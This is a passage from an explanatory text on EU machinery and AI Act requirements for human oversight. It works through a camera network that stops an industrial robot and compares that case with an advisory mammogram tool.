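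From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, by August 2028 at the latest, machines will have to meet the existing rules on learning systems, but no direct equivalent of Article 14 will apply to them. In the meantime, the European Union lets manufacturers use AI Act standards to show that they meet the AI requirements in machinery law. This helps little with human oversight because no harmonised standard covers it yet.

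### A camera that stops a robot

Suppose an industrial robot works in a fenced cell with an open entrance. A camera is pointed at the entrance, and a trained network processes its images to detect people. When the network detects someone, a safety controller stops the robot without an operator's approval.

If an operator had to approve each stop, the entrance and the robot would have to be farther apart. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If detection, signalling and stopping take half a second in total, a person gets 0.8 metres closer before the robot stops. Waiting 1.5 seconds for an operator's approval would add 2.4 metres. The detection zone would then have to begin at least 3.2 metres from the robot's reach, before any allowance for an outstretched arm, and the operator would have to watch the screen all day.

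Each image in which the network misses the person also uses up some of this margin, because at ten images a second the person can get 16 centimetres closer before the next image. The supplier therefore needs to report the network's average detection rate and also how many images in a row it can miss when people crouch, carry boxes or wear unusual clothing.

People still oversee this function, but mostly at other times:

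| When | Who | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Manufacturer, and a notified body where the law requires one | The size of the zone, the permitted miss rate, the stopping time |
| At installation | The company that sets up the cell | Where the camera goes, and whether it has blind spots |
| During the stop | Nobody approves it, but anyone nearby can press an emergency stop | Whether to stop a robot that has failed to react |
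| Before restarting | Operator | Whether the cell is empty |
| Afterwards | Engineers and authorities | Whether the records justify a change or withdrawal |

The restart is the best point for real-time human judgement, because the operator has time to check while the robot is stopped. A worker who bends down behind the machine may be hidden from the camera, and the robot could hit them if it restarted as soon as the image looked empty. A reset button outside the cell, where the operator can see the whole area, makes a person check first. The emergency stop is only a backup and, under the Machinery Regulation, cannot replace other safeguards.

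A false stop is less dangerous for a robot than for a car, which may be hit from behind. The supplier can therefore set a low confidence threshold for detecting people and accept more false stops. But even if the network wrongly detected a person in only one image per million, at ten images a second it would stop the robot about every 28 hours. Operators who grow tired of these stops may cover or bypass the camera to make production easier, which can remove the protection. The manufacturer should make the function hard to disable and record any attempt to do so.

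A cautious manufacturer could also put a conventional light curtain across the entrance to stop the robot when someone breaks a beam. The camera would then slow the robot earlier, as a person approached. If the network missed someone, the light curtain would still stop the robot. This protects the worker better than an explanation of the network's output would.

### Advice and action

The supplier of an AI tool that advises people has to test the person and the model together. A mammogram tool's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of its errors doctors will correct. For the robot camera, the equivalent test covers the whole technical chain, from when a person steps into the cell to when the robot has stopped moving. Testing how well operators interpret the camera's heat maps would show almost nothing about whether that chain works.

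The doctor and the worker in the robot's cell can also use explanations at different times. The doctor can use one before acting, if it gives a reason to doubt the recommendation as well as reasons to accept it. The worker can use one only after the robot has stopped.

The same model can move from one role to the other without a change to its code. Suppose a hospital connects the mammogram software to its booking system, which orders a follow-up scan unless a doctor cancels it within an hour. The doctor now has to notice a mistake and intervene, whereas before, the hospital ordered no follow-up scan until a doctor decided to. Tests of the software as an adviser would not show how often a busy doctor cancels a mistaken order in time, so the supplier and the hospital would need to assess it again.
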